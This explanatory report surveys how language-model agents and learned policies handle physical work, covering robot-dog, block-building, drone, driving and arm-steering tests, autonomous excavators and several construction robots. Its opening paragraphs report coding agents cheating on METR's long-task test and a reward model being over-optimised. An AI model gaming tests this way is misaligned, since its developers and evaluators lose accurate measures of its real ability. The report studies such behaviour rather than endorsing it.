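where $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit and $\beta$ the growing harm from the small model's errors. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, for illustration, the true score rises to 2.5 at $d=5$ and is back to zero at $d=10$, while the small model's score keeps going up. Larger reward models delayed the decline. Stopping at the peak would avoid it, but finding the peak requires some measurements of the true result.

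Coding agents exploit tests as well. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts it classified as cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. An automatic reward that accepted those attempts would have taught the model to cheat more.

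Measures of human productivity can stop reflecting what they were meant to measure in the same way. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) describes a study in which the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton tracked 718 firms. After adopting coding agents, the firms wrote about 30% more lines of code, which a manager counting only lines would have seen as a clear improvement. But the firms did not resolve significantly more of the issues on their task lists, and reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes to each submission. The study was observational, and stricter approval rules after outages may explain part of the result.

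Occasional checks of the true result can catch the worst cases without thousands of measurements. If the sealant has cracked on 15% of three-year-old roofs, opening up 50 of them at random has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one cracked seal. Inspecting 50 roofs would not be enough to distinguish a 1% leak rate from a 2% one. A company can therefore find out fairly cheaply that its robot has learned something disastrous, but only after waiting three winters.

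## Can language-model agents carry their skill at coding into physical tasks?

Language models became good programmers partly because code offers verifiable rewards. Programs can also control robots, so this skill might carry over to physical work. Tests from 2025 and early 2026 suggested that only part of it did, because agents quickly got robots connected and running but did badly when they had to move objects. Results from autumn 2026 are much better, at least for tasks where nothing moves while the model is processing.

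### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its researchers, none of whom had much experience with robots, to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). The company randomly split them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude, its AI model. Each team first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote its own program for steering it, and finally tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

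In one day, the team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and a lot of wrong advice about it online. The other team dismissed the easiest method because of that advice, and the organizers eventually gave them a hint.

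The team with Claude made mistakes too. It told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organizer had to grab the robot. It also trained its ball detector to recognise green balls, which worked until the ball was on green artificial grass. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball and push it around but could not bring it back.

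In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and let it move on to each new task. They ran three trials.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
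| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five timed tasks | Did not finish | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Claude Opus 4.1, the model that had helped the human team in 2025, could not even connect to the robot on its own. The human teams were beginners, so the table does not show how Opus 4.7 compares with a roboticist.

Opus 4.7 still did not get the robot to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but not with enough control to get it there. The robot was capable of the task, since the volunteers had done it with the handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it autonomously. Ilie and colleagues think that current Claude models could very likely write such a program too, given more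 time and supporting software.

### Why was the ball harder than the sensors?

Connecting to a camera is much like other programming. The connection either works or produces an error message, and a failed attempt changes nothing, so the agent can immediately try again. But when the robot pushes a ball, each push changes the situation for the next one. The robot has to see where the ball went, work out how far it is off course and adjust, a process engineers call a closed loop.

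Suppose the ball is $e_n$ centimetres off course after push $n$, and the program tries to correct a share $k$ of that error with the next push. If the ball moves $g$ times as far as the programmer assumed, then

$$e_{n+1}=(1-kg)\,e_n.$$

With $k=1$ and $g=1$, a single push removes the error. But if the ball is light and moves 2.5 times as far as expected, an error of 10 centimetres to the left becomes 15 to the right, then 22.5 to the left. A more cautious program with $k=0.4$ would work in both cases, although a ball that moved as expected would need several pushes. The programmer can find a suitable $k$ by watching a few pushes, but not by reading the code.

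A language model can also steer a robot directly instead of writing a program, but then the model's speed matters. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions per second. The models they tested needed 2.5 to 5 seconds for each decision, even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused the simulator during each decision, but no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

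Slow decisions do not explain every failure. A robot arm fixed to a table can wait while a model decides, yet the best model steering one directly completed only 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks. Many models had trouble judging where things were. When Berman and colleagues added a cursor that a model could move over the camera image to identify the object at that point and its distance, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading also helped every model that steered a simulated robot dog.

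None of the models completed a lap of the office corridors on a real robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 judged a small bin to be safely to the left, but the robot walked into it and dragged it along. Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

### Building with blocks

An agent may also have to discover a method on its own. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated robot arm that has to arrange cubes into a given structure. The agent reads the cubes' positions as text. It can command whole movements, such as picking up a cube and placing it somewhere, so it doesn't have to control every joint.

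One of the structures is a T made of three cubes, each 4 centimetres wide. The centres of the two upper cubes must be 2 centimetres to either side of the middle, directly above the edges of the lower cube, so the upper cubes tend to slide off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach $2\sqrt{2}\approx 2.8$ centimetres from the middle and support both upper cubes.

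Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. One version of the test gave each agent a single episode, and the other gave it three and let it carry written notes from one to the next. With notes, the agents averaged over 90% on 23 easy structures, which required little more than picking and placing. Gemini 3 Flash with notes did best on the 27 hard structures, solving two, while nearly all the other agents solved none.

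*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, reports that in the T task Opus 4.6 kept placing a cube in the same unstable position and finally concluded that at most two of the three cubes could be in place. In another task, two cubes had to be one above the other in mid-air, which the robot can achieve by gripping both at once. The model proposed that an invisible base might hold them up, although cubes in its first attempt had already come to rest on the ground. Ghugare and colleagues consider lack of exploration the main problem, because the agents almost always did what they expected to work rather than trying something just to see what would happen. The agents also tried to put cubes where others already stood and seldom nudged a cube into place.

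These failures are informative because BuilderBench removes the usual obstacles to practice. The task can be reset without effort, and the agent can immediately read whether each cube is in the right place. Reversible actions and measurable results are therefore not enough if an agent does not use them to experiment. But the researchers ran each test only once, and three episodes give an agent little time to learn. The agents also worked without images, though they built easy structures of up to nine cubes from text alone.

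Newer models may explore better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. The games are not physical, so these results do not show that Astra would solve the block problems, but they suggest that the reluctance to experiment was a weakness of particular models.

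### Delivering butter and flying a drone

The company Andon Labs has tested language models on robots that need little manual skill. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a small wheeled robot with ready-made navigation software. The models had to find a package that probably contained butter, take it to someone and wait for that person to pick it up. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people operating the same robot remotely completed 95%. In five attempts each, no model noticed that the person had moved from the place marked on the map. Grok 4 once announced its delivery and drove to its charger six seconds later. A version of Gemini with extra training for robotics did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

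Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested 15 models on programming a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and wrote a reference program for each with the help of coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the reference on four parts but fell short on the fifth, turning videos of the office into a three-dimensional map. When Fable 5 controlled a real drone, errors in its map led it to mistake a wall for a doorway and fly into the wall.

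Yet the same model's program followed a person more closely than the reference program did. Following someone also requires closed-loop control, so language models can write programs for such tasks. This may be easier when they can test and revise the program. The five parts ran in simulation, and in one attempt Fable 5 built its own simplified copy of the environment to find faults before submitting its code. The beach ball task was also harder in one respect, because the robot had to control another object by pushing it rather than control only itself, as a drone does.

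Fable 5 was inconsistent. Its average attempt reached the reference level on three of the five parts. The tests covered only slow flight in one office.

### Steering instead of programming

In autumn 2026, several groups let models steer robot arms one movement at a time. *Claude plays robotics* had tried this with poor results, but the new models were much better at it. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes a typical setup. The model receives camera images, the robot's state and a record of what has happened so far. It outputs a position for the gripper, ordinary software moves the arm there, and the model gets new images before choosing the next position.

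Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, had GPT-6 Astra control a robot in simulated tasks that require memory. It succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes without any training on the tasks. The best specialized system had reached 60.8%, and people had scored 90.5%, though they used a different interface that gave them ready-made skills. At Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, had a general-purpose model control real robots in twelve tasks. The model succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, while a strong vision-language-action model failed about 20 times as often.

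These results go against the earlier pattern, but they do not show that coding skill explains the improvement. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared two ways of using Astra on the same two-armed robot. In the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the right container. A program that Astra had written succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes, while Astra steering the robot directly succeeded in 90%. The program failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because Astra had to anticipate every case when writing it. A model that looks again after each movement can respond to what it sees. However, each directly steered attempt cost about \$5.

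Astra also relied on the software that converted its target positions into joint movements. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), Astra's success rate on 20 simulated tasks fell to 20% when it had to control the joints itself. The paper concludes that the model's success does not come mainly from knowledge of how robots move.

Tests with a real car gave similar results. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let models drive a Toyota Corolla around a course of traffic cones while a person kept a foot over the brake. 钛媒体's *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026) explains that the models chose a direction and speed, which existing driver-assistance software turned into steering and braking. GPT-6 Astra got halfway on its first attempt and finished on its second, covering 135 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, or about 1.5 kilometres per hour. The best attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and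 GPT-5.6 Sol covered 45%, 11% and 6% of the course. Tangermann's *Scientists Download Frontier AI Model Into Self-Driving Car Let It Loose* (2026) reports that most attempts ended before the first corner, generally because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on.

Speed and precision are still problems. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found Astra's abilities "sharply polarized", with weak control of precise and fast movements. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that Astra outranked all 40 public policies on the same benchmark, but that the early results need replication. Most of Astra's failures in the memory tests came from stopping too soon or pressing a button at the wrong moment. A model that steers this way would probably still find a rolling ball difficult.

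### The model, the robot or the connection?

Some of these trials are too small to support firm conclusions. A model that could fetch the ball 60% of the time would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of failing three times in a row, so the clumsy pushing that Ilie and colleagues observed is better evidence than the number of failures. Toropov's comparison is also small, but 18 successes against 6 in the same 20 scenes is too large a difference to attribute to chance. It covers only one robot and one kind of task, though. If Apple's 108 trials were independent, the true success rate would probably be between 91% and 99%. But they covered only twelve tasks, so they are much weaker evidence of how the system would do on a thirteenth.

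The hardware was seldom the main obstacle, since people could steer the robot dog, the butter robot and the car through the same tasks. But researchers had chosen tasks that the machines could do, so hardware may matter more for other tasks.

Success depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Toropov tripled Astra's success rate by changing only how it controlled the arm. Combining a model with a trained policy can work worse than using one of them alone. When Berman and colleagues let models supervise a policy already trained for kitchen tasks, every model did worse than the policy alone, partly because some overruled good suggestions. Jedlicki and colleagues found that Astra did better by steering the arm itself than by directing a trained policy, which succeeded in 79.1% of episodes.

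The choice of model matters just as much. In DrivingBench, every model had the same car and the same commands, but their best results ranged from 6% to 100% of the course. The models also differed in how much they gained from practice. Astra and Fable 5.1 both got further on later attempts, when their earlier attempts were still in the conversation. Bagherieh and colleagues gave their system a lasting memory of past episodes, and its failure rate on simulated two-armed tasks fell by a factor of 4.6. An agent can therefore learn from a few physical attempts without retraining, as long as it isn't wrecked in the process. In these tests, someone was usually there to prevent that by braking the car or catching the dog.

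## How well do autonomous excavators work on real ground?

Engineers usually train digging policies in simulation because a 12-ton excavator, unlike a robot dog, is too heavy for a researcher to catch. On real soil, such policies have dug about as well as a professional operator. They do worse when the ground contains rocks or scrap metal, mostly because the machine's sensors lose track of these objects.

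### Why is soil hard to simulate?

To simulate digging, engineers need to know how strongly the soil resists the bucket. Many use the fundamental equation of earth-moving, which Reece published in 1964:

$$F=w\,\big(u\,d^2N_u+c\,d\,N_c+a\,d\,N_a+q\,d\,N_q\big)$$

$F$ is the force on a blade of width $w$ cutting to depth $d$. The soil weighs $u$ per cubic metre, and $q$ is any load on each square metre of its surface. $c$ measures the soil's cohesion, or how strongly it sticks together, and $a$ measures how strongly it sticks to the blade. Each $N$ is a number that depends on friction and the blade's angle.

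*Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* gives values for a soft soil with no cohesion and a hard soil with a cohesion of 105,000 pascals. For a bucket one metre wide cutting 20 centimetres deep, with $N_u$ and $N_c$ both equal to 2, the force is about 1.6 kilonewtons in the soft soil and 44 kilonewtons in the hard soil, even without the last two terms. The hard soil is only 8% heavier, so almost all of the difference comes from cohesion, which a camera cannot detect.

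Cohesion also changes from place to place and from day to day. Soil properties can vary within a single scoop, as Egli (2024) points out in *Learning-Based Excavator Automation*, a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich. Thin films of water hold damp sand together, so a trench wall may stand in the morning and collapse after the sun dries it or rain floods it. Digging changes the soil too, because loosened soil takes up more space and slides more easily than undisturbed ground. In *Soil-Adaptive Autonomous Excavation*, Yajima, Katsuma and colleagues (2026) estimate the soil's density from this swelling and adjust the excavator's path accordingly.

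The hydraulic arm also adds errors. It responds late because oil has to flow through valves into the cylinders before anything moves, and a very small command may produce no movement. On the scaled-down excavator that Zhao and colleagues used, the boom's cylinder could move almost twice as fast in one direction as in the other. The boulder policy trained with delays of up to 1.2 seconds and chose a new command six times a second, so it might send about seven commands before the first took effect.

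### Equations or particles?

An equation takes so little computation that a policy can train on thousands of simulated excavators at once, but it gives only the force on the bucket. Particle simulation can model a trench wall caving in, or a steel beam slipping out of the bucket and disappearing under loose soil, because it represents the soil as many separate bodies and calculates how they collide with each other, the bucket and any buried object.

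Simulating soil and buried obstacles takes far more computation than simulating the excavator alone. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, each scoop took about 20 times as long to simulate with a buried obstacle as with no soil. The researchers ran 64 simulated excavators at once without soil but only 16 with buried obstacles.

The particles were also a crude substitute for soil. They were cubes with edges of about 20 centimetres, each weighing 10 to 30 kilograms. But they could cover an obstacle, slide off it and cover it again, which was what the policy had to be trained on.

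Published error figures do not show whether a detailed simulator or an equation adjusted during digging is more accurate. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo, 2025) reviews tests of AGX Dynamics, a detailed physics simulator. One test found errors of 10% to 25% in digging forces and soil movement at real-time speed, and another found a difference of about 10% from reality when filling a bucket. *Data-Efficient Excavation Force Estimation for Wheel Loaders* (2025) instead adjusts the parameters of the earth-moving equation after each scoop to predict the force of the next. Its predictions were off by 10% to 15% in the main tests, but those forces came from AGX Dynamics, not real soil, so the simulator's own errors could add to that on a real site.

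### Adapting to the soil

Researchers at ETH Zurich have tested a series of learned controllers on a 12-ton Menzi Muck excavator, starting with one for the arm. Conventional controllers for hydraulic arms need an accurate model of the machine and a lot of expert tuning. The researchers instead trained an actuator model, like the one for ANYmal, on recordings of the machine at work, then used that model to train a control policy in simulation.

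The first version, in Egli and Hutter's *Towards RL-Based Hydraulic Excavator Automation* (2020), steered the bucket towards a moving target position. It ignored the bucket's angle, and it always lagged behind the target because it moved only when there was still some distance to cover. An improved version accounted for the bucket's speed and angle. According to *A General Approach for the Automation of Hydraulic Excavator Arms* (2022), it followed paths more accurately than a commercial grading controller that experts had tuned by hand.

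An excavator that follows a planned path accurately can still fail at digging, because if the soil is harder than expected, the bucket may stall or the machine may lift itself off the ground. In 2022, the group therefore introduced a policy that changes its path during the scoop. The group trained it only in simulation, using the earth-moving equation to calculate the forces and varying the soil's properties widely. The policy had no measurement of the soil, but it could respond to resistance because it received the positions, speeds and torques of the arm's joints. The excavator estimates these torques from the pressure in its cylinders.

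This first policy assumed flat ground. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation* (2024) added a depth limit and information about the shape of the terrain. The researchers tested the new policy in a wide range of soils and used it to dig a complete trench. They describe the results as competitive with a professional operator's. The simple equation was therefore accurate enough for ordinary digging, as long as the policy could adapt to the resistance it met.

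### Digging a whole pit

A building pit takes hundreds of scoops, and a bad choice early on can cause trouble hours later. If an excavator digs in the wrong order or dumps soil in the wrong place, it can block its own way. Terenzi and Hutter (2023), in *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning*, built a system that plans the work at three levels:

1. It divides the site into strips and decides in what order the machine should dig them, so that it never has to cross a hole it has already dug.
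2. At each stop, it decides which soil within reach to dig and where to put it.
3. For each scoop, it tries 30 starting points in a quick calculation and chooses the one that should bring up the most soil.

None of this involved a learned policy. The calculation used only the shape of the ground and ignored forces, since it was meant to work out where the soil would end up.

The excavator dug a pit of 15.6 by 11.5 metres, about a metre deep, in 4 hours and 25 minutes. It took 380 scoops and moved about 300 tons of soil, some of it more than once because there was no truck to take it away. Digging a scoop, dumping it and returning took 32 seconds on average, close to the 30 seconds reported elsewhere for human operators. Terenzi and Hutter warn against reading much into this comparison, because cycle time depends on the machine, the soil and the method of unloading.

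The pit floor was 9.7 centimetres from its planned height on average, and a final smoothing pass reduced this to 7.2 centimetres. Noise in the laser scanner and uncertainty in the satellite height measurement contributed to the error. Werner, Eyschen and colleagues aimed for a finer finish in the more recent *High Precision Hydraulic Excavator Control for Heavy Duty Grading*, and report precise levelling at the speed of an expert operator on machines with two different kinds of hydraulics.

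The system still needed people to prepare the job. The researchers mapped the site beforehand, drew the pit and the permitted dumping areas on a satellite map, and marked a wire fence by hand because the scanner could not detect it. The choice of dumping areas mattered a lot. When the researchers banned dumping behind the strips in one simulated test, the excavator ran out of places to put soil and trapped itself.

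### Picking up boulders

Removing rocks requires a different skill from digging soil. In simulation, ETH's policy for ordinary digging picked up 86% of small rocks in soft soil, where they came up with the earth around them, but none of the large rocks in hard soil. Human operators usually lift boulders with the ordinary digging bucket, since changing to a gripper takes time. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* describes a policy that learned to lift boulders with the same kind of bucket.

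The researchers scanned 50 real rocks and put copies in the simulator, varying their size, weight and friction. Training had five stages. At first, the rock lay right in front of the bucket in soft soil, and the policy mainly had to learn to lift it. In later stages, the policy had to dig at the correct angle, cope with different soils, line up with rocks further away and avoid digging off-centre. The policy moved to the next stage once it had succeeded in more than 80% of the last 1,000 episodes.

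On the real excavator, a person chose the rock by marking five pixels in a camera image. A vision model then tracked the rock from one image to the next, and the system used this to select 20 laser-scan points on the rock's surface. The policy received these points along with the state of the arm and bucket. It was not given the soil type, but it dragged the bucket along the surface of hard soil and dug straight into soft soil.

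The real tests used rocks about 0.4 and 0.7 metres across, with ten attempts for each combination of rock and soil. An operator with about 300 hours of experience did the same tasks. The large rocks were bigger in simulation, at 0.8 to 1 metre, so the first two columns are not exactly comparable.

| Rock and soil | Policy in simulation | Policy on the real machine | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
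| Small, soft soil | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Large, soft soil | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Small, hard soil | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Large, hard soil | 88% | 60% | 70% |
| Overall | 94% | 70% | 83% |

The policy succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, or 70%, compared with 83% for the operator. If the operator also made 40 attempts, that would be about 33 successes, and a difference of five could easily be due to chance. A single operator with 300 hours of experience is also not a high standard, since that is less than two months of full-time work.

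The policy did worst with small rocks in hard soil. The sensors were on the cab, so when the bucket came close to a small rock, it blocked their view and the vision model lost track of the rock. The bucket blocked the operator's view too, but people remember where a rock was. Perception problems caused most of the failures. Partly buried rocks were another such problem, because the scanner could measure only the exposed part.

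Some failures came from the simulated physics. Real soil gradually filled the bucket and left no room for the rock, and the simulator did not model how rock and soil move together. The cab also turned less precisely than in simulation, so large rocks sometimes jammed against the side of the bucket. In hard soil, rocks often slid along the ground instead of entering the bucket, but the human operator had the same problem.

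### Removing buried steel

*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* avoids the problem of the hidden rock by using a camera to observe the ground only while the bucket is raised. The policy then chooses four numbers: two coordinates for where to dig, a depth, and a distance to drag the bucket. Ordinary software turns these into a complete movement. After each scoop, the camera observes the ground again and the policy chooses the next scoop.

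To save computing time, the researchers began training with the obstacle on a bare surface, then put it on a layer of soil, and finally buried it. The policy reached a success rate of over 90% within three days, while a policy trained with buried obstacles from the start reached about 20% after a week.

The researchers then tested the policy on a real 12-ton Hitachi excavator, with I-shaped and L-shaped steel obstacles in uneven ground. The policy again succeeded more than 90% of the time. A policy trained without varying the soil, obstacles and camera settings succeeded less than 20% of the time, as did a simple program that aimed every scoop at the same distance from the obstacle's centre. That program often pushed the obstacle out of reach. They also demonstrated the learned policy in the rain and while digging a 10-metre trench with obstacles in it.

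The policy took about 230 seconds to remove an obstacle, compared with 100 for experienced human operators. It was slower mainly because the system could not detect an obstacle falling out of the bucket during a scoop, so it moved slowly to keep the obstacle in. The human operators made more scoops, but each was much quicker.

The main problem in both projects was tracking an object, which better simulated soil would not have solved. The boulder policy needed the rock's position after it had disappeared behind the bucket, and the obstacle policy needed a way to detect whether the steel was still in the bucket. Both projects tested only a few kinds of object. The obstacle detector was trained on hand-labelled photographs and would need many more to recognise tree trunks or unfamiliar debris. The policy also assumes level ground, but on a slope the force of digging could make the machine slide.

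### Learning to dig from people

Zhao and colleagues used simulation only to train the policy that carries the bucket. A second policy, which fills the bucket, learned by imitating 104 scoops that professional operators had made with the same scaled-down machine. The operators averaged 32 seconds for a full cycle, so the demonstrations took less than an hour of work.

The imitating policy collected 6.5 kilograms per scoop on average, compared with 2.7 for a fixed sequence of movements. In three runs of five scoops each, the whole system worked without help and averaged 6.3 kilograms, slightly less than the professional operators' 7.0. The system took 39 to 47 seconds per scoop, including the time to start up and finish each run, which the operators' times exclude.

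Another part of the system decides where to dig next. If it simply chooses the highest point of the pile, noise in the laser scans keeps shifting the target. In 1,062 scans of piles that nobody was touching, the target jumped by more than 10 centimetres 300 times. A rule that switched only when a clearly better target persisted over several scans made one such jump. But this steadier aim barely affected the load. In six paired trials, it raised the average load from 6.4 to 6.7 kilograms, and more than half of the gain came from one pair.

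An hour of demonstrations was therefore enough for one machine in one type of soil. It is unclear how many demonstrations a company would need to cover clay, gravel and frozen ground. Runs of five scoops are also too short to show whether errors would accumulate over a working day.

### Excavators with empty cabs

Autonomous excavators have also begun to do paid work. Bedrock Robotics, founded partly by former engineers from the self-driving car company Waymo, adds sensors and a computer to excavators that contractors already own. The company says installation takes no more than a day and requires no permanent changes (Move the Needle, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service*, 2026). A site manager sets the initial plan, and the system then chooses and carries out the movements.

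Bedrock first tested its machines under supervision on active building sites. Bedrock says it began paid digging with no operator in the cab in mid-August 2026. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) lists Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction as customers. Bedrock is working for Sundt at a water treatment project in Nevada and is also moving earth in Texas with Champion Site Prep.

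Bedrock Robotics describes its system as machine learning that has to keep reinterpreting the ground as the bucket reshapes it. It is unclear from this description whether the system learned to dig in simulation, from recordings of human operators, or both. *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* mentions "tens of thousands of hours in the field", but not how many were autonomous.

Even when an excavator's cab is empty, a person outside could watch the machine, stop it remotely or keep workers out of its reach, any of which would make the system's job easier. Move the Needle describes the excavators as working alongside construction crews. This is harder than digging in a closed area, but how much harder depends on how close the crews are allowed to come.

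To compare Bedrock's excavators with a human operator, a contractor would need to know how much soil the machines move per hour, how far the finished surface is from the plan, and how often people have to step in. The company promises safety and speed on its website but doesn't give these figures. Investors are still confident in the company, whose valuation rose from $1.75 billion in February to $4.1 billion in October, according to *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026).

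The paid contracts are better evidence than the valuation, because they show that some contractors will rely on the machines for real jobs. Bedrock also met its February target of working without operators before the end of the year. But a company can choose jobs that suit its machines, such as moving large amounts of earth where there is little underground to hit.

### Could an excavator learn on the job?

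The five differences between a building site and a software sandbox affect excavators as they do other machines, but not all of them seriously hinder learning. Soil varies enormously, for example, but ETH's policies could adapt to much of this variation because each scoop immediately gave them information about the soil's resistance.

The shape of the hole is also easy to measure. A laser scan after each scoop shows how much soil the machine has removed and how much remains. At 32 seconds per cycle, one excavator could collect more than 100 scans an hour, enough to compare a few ways of filling the bucket within a day but far too few to train a policy from scratch.

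The scan is a less reliable check on the finished job if the machine uses the same sensors to dig. If its satellite receiver overestimates its height by five centimetres, it will dig five centimetres too deep and measure the depth as correct. A separate survey would reveal the mistake. Other results take longer to appear, such as whether a wall stays up or the ground settles under a foundation. Construction Equipment's *Excavator Production Heroes Take the Textbook To the Trench* points out that the operator is the first to notice changes in the soil that require stronger supports or a gentler slope. If the cab is empty, sensors or someone outside must detect those changes.

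Many digging mistakes are easy to correct. If the bucket drops soil in the wrong place, another scoop can move it. A crew can refill a hole that is too deep, although under a foundation they must also compact the new soil. An excavator could therefore safely practise filling its bucket on a spoil heap, where a bad scoop wastes half a minute.

An excavator can't practice this way on buried cables or gas pipes, and it may not be able to tell from the soil's resistance that it is about to break one. In the earlier example, the force on the bucket differed by more than 40 kilonewtons between soft and hard ground, so the machine could miss the extra force needed to break a thin pipe.

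An excavator that is good at removing obstacles could still tear out a live gas pipe. The obstacle-removal policy starts only when part of the object is visible, and its reward depends on getting the object out of the ground and keeping the bucket close to it, with no penalty for damage. Engineers could add that penalty in simulation, but the policy would still need a way to distinguish which objects to leave alone.

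The test holes that crews already dig can provide this information for known lines, but people would still be doing the most delicate digging.

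## Which other building tasks can robots do, and what limits them?

Robots have better information for most other building tasks than they do for digging. A plan shows where each wall, pipe and brick belongs, and most of the materials come from a factory. Robots already mark floors, drill ceilings, tie reinforcing steel, finish walls and lay bricks on real sites. Engineers program most of what these robots do, and people make part of the site predictable for them.

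### Marking floors and drilling ceilings

Before building an office's inner walls, workers mark on the concrete floor where the walls will go. Traditionally, two people do this with tape measures and chalk lines. A layout robot is a small wheeled printer that draws the same lines from a digital drawing. Deutsche Telekom, which sells connections for such machines, describes a job where HP's SitePrint robot marked 225 square metres an hour for the builder Acciona, compared with 40 by hand. The whole job took 37.4 hours. One operator watched the robot and a technician prepared the drawings, so the robot saved time more than it reduced the number of people.

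Dusty Robotics' *The Construction Robot That Prints Your Model on the Floor* explains how a robot prints a building's layout on the floor. Electricians, plumbers and other trades first review a shared digital model of the building and approve what the robot will print. An operator then calibrates the robot against control points, which are marks whose positions surveyors have measured. The lines come from the model, so the robot doesn't have to learn where they go, though AI helps it steer around obstacles. Dusty Robotics' *The Floor Layout Robot That Prints Your Model on the Slab* gives its accuracy as 1.6 millimetres, compared with about 3 to 6 millimetres for tape and chalk.

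Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings for the anchors that hold up pipes and cables. It follows a digital plan, and an operator positions it with a total station, a surveying instrument that measures angles and distances. Hilti says the robot can map the ridges of a corrugated metal ceiling, move planned holes to permitted places and, if necessary, scan for pipes and beams before it drills.

A contractor in Austin, Texas, tried the Jaibot on a new headquarters building. Clark (2025), in *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary*, reports that one operator used it to drill 355 of 378 holes in 12 working hours, or about 30 an hour. Hilti advertises 500 holes a day, which would take almost 17 hours at that pace. The contractor still saved about two weeks, because the robot needed no marks on the floor and could start before workers had poured the concrete floor. Clark gives no manual drilling rate for comparison.

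The robot could not reach ceilings higher than 16.5 feet (5 metres). *Holistic Construction Automation with Modular Robots* (2024) reports that the Jaibot and similar machines work mostly in unobstructed spaces and at preset heights. It adds that drilling is difficult for robots in general because the tool shakes the machine and its sensors cannot locate the surface precisely.

### Tying steel and finishing walls

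A concrete bridge deck contains mats of crossed steel bars, and workers bend down to tie the bars together with wire where they cross. The TyBot robot travels over the mat, uses vision to find each crossing and ties it. It needs no design files or advance programming, according to Equipment World's *TyBot, the Concrete Rebar Tying Robot*. On a bridge in Wisconsin it made 17,823 ties in two shifts, Construction Dive reports. It makes more than 1,100 ties an hour, according to its maker, while a worker typically makes 150 to 250.

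PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transport department, says the robot successfully ties 98% to 99% of crossings. A technician follows it and marks missed crossings with paint for workers to tie by hand. A job the size of the Wisconsin bridge would leave roughly 180 to 360 of these, which would take one person up to about two and a half hours. How much the robot does alone may also vary. *Next gen innovation*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), describes one worker controlling TyBot with a joystick, whereas Equipment World describes a console for monitoring a machine that is not under remote control.

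Drywall finishers cover the seams between wall panels with a paste called joint compound. Canvas built a robot arm on a mobile base that sprays the compound and later sands it. A worker brings the machine to the wall and enters the dimensions. Bluebeam explains that the robot then maps the surface and finds the seams without a building model. Workers still tape the seams and finish the more complicated shapes, according to Contractor News' *Drywall Finishing Gets Robotic Assistance*.

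How much time a drywall-finishing robot saves depends on the estimate for manual work. Mobility Engineering's *Drywall Finishing Robots Accelerate Construction Schedules* (2025) reports that the robot reduces five to seven days of work to about two. Bluebeam says the manual process takes three days for the standard grade of smoothness, which would make the saving only about one day. Walls & Ceilings reports a spraying rate of 2,000 square feet (186 square metres) a day, but spraying is only one stage, and the compound has to dry before the robot can sand it.

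### Laying bricks

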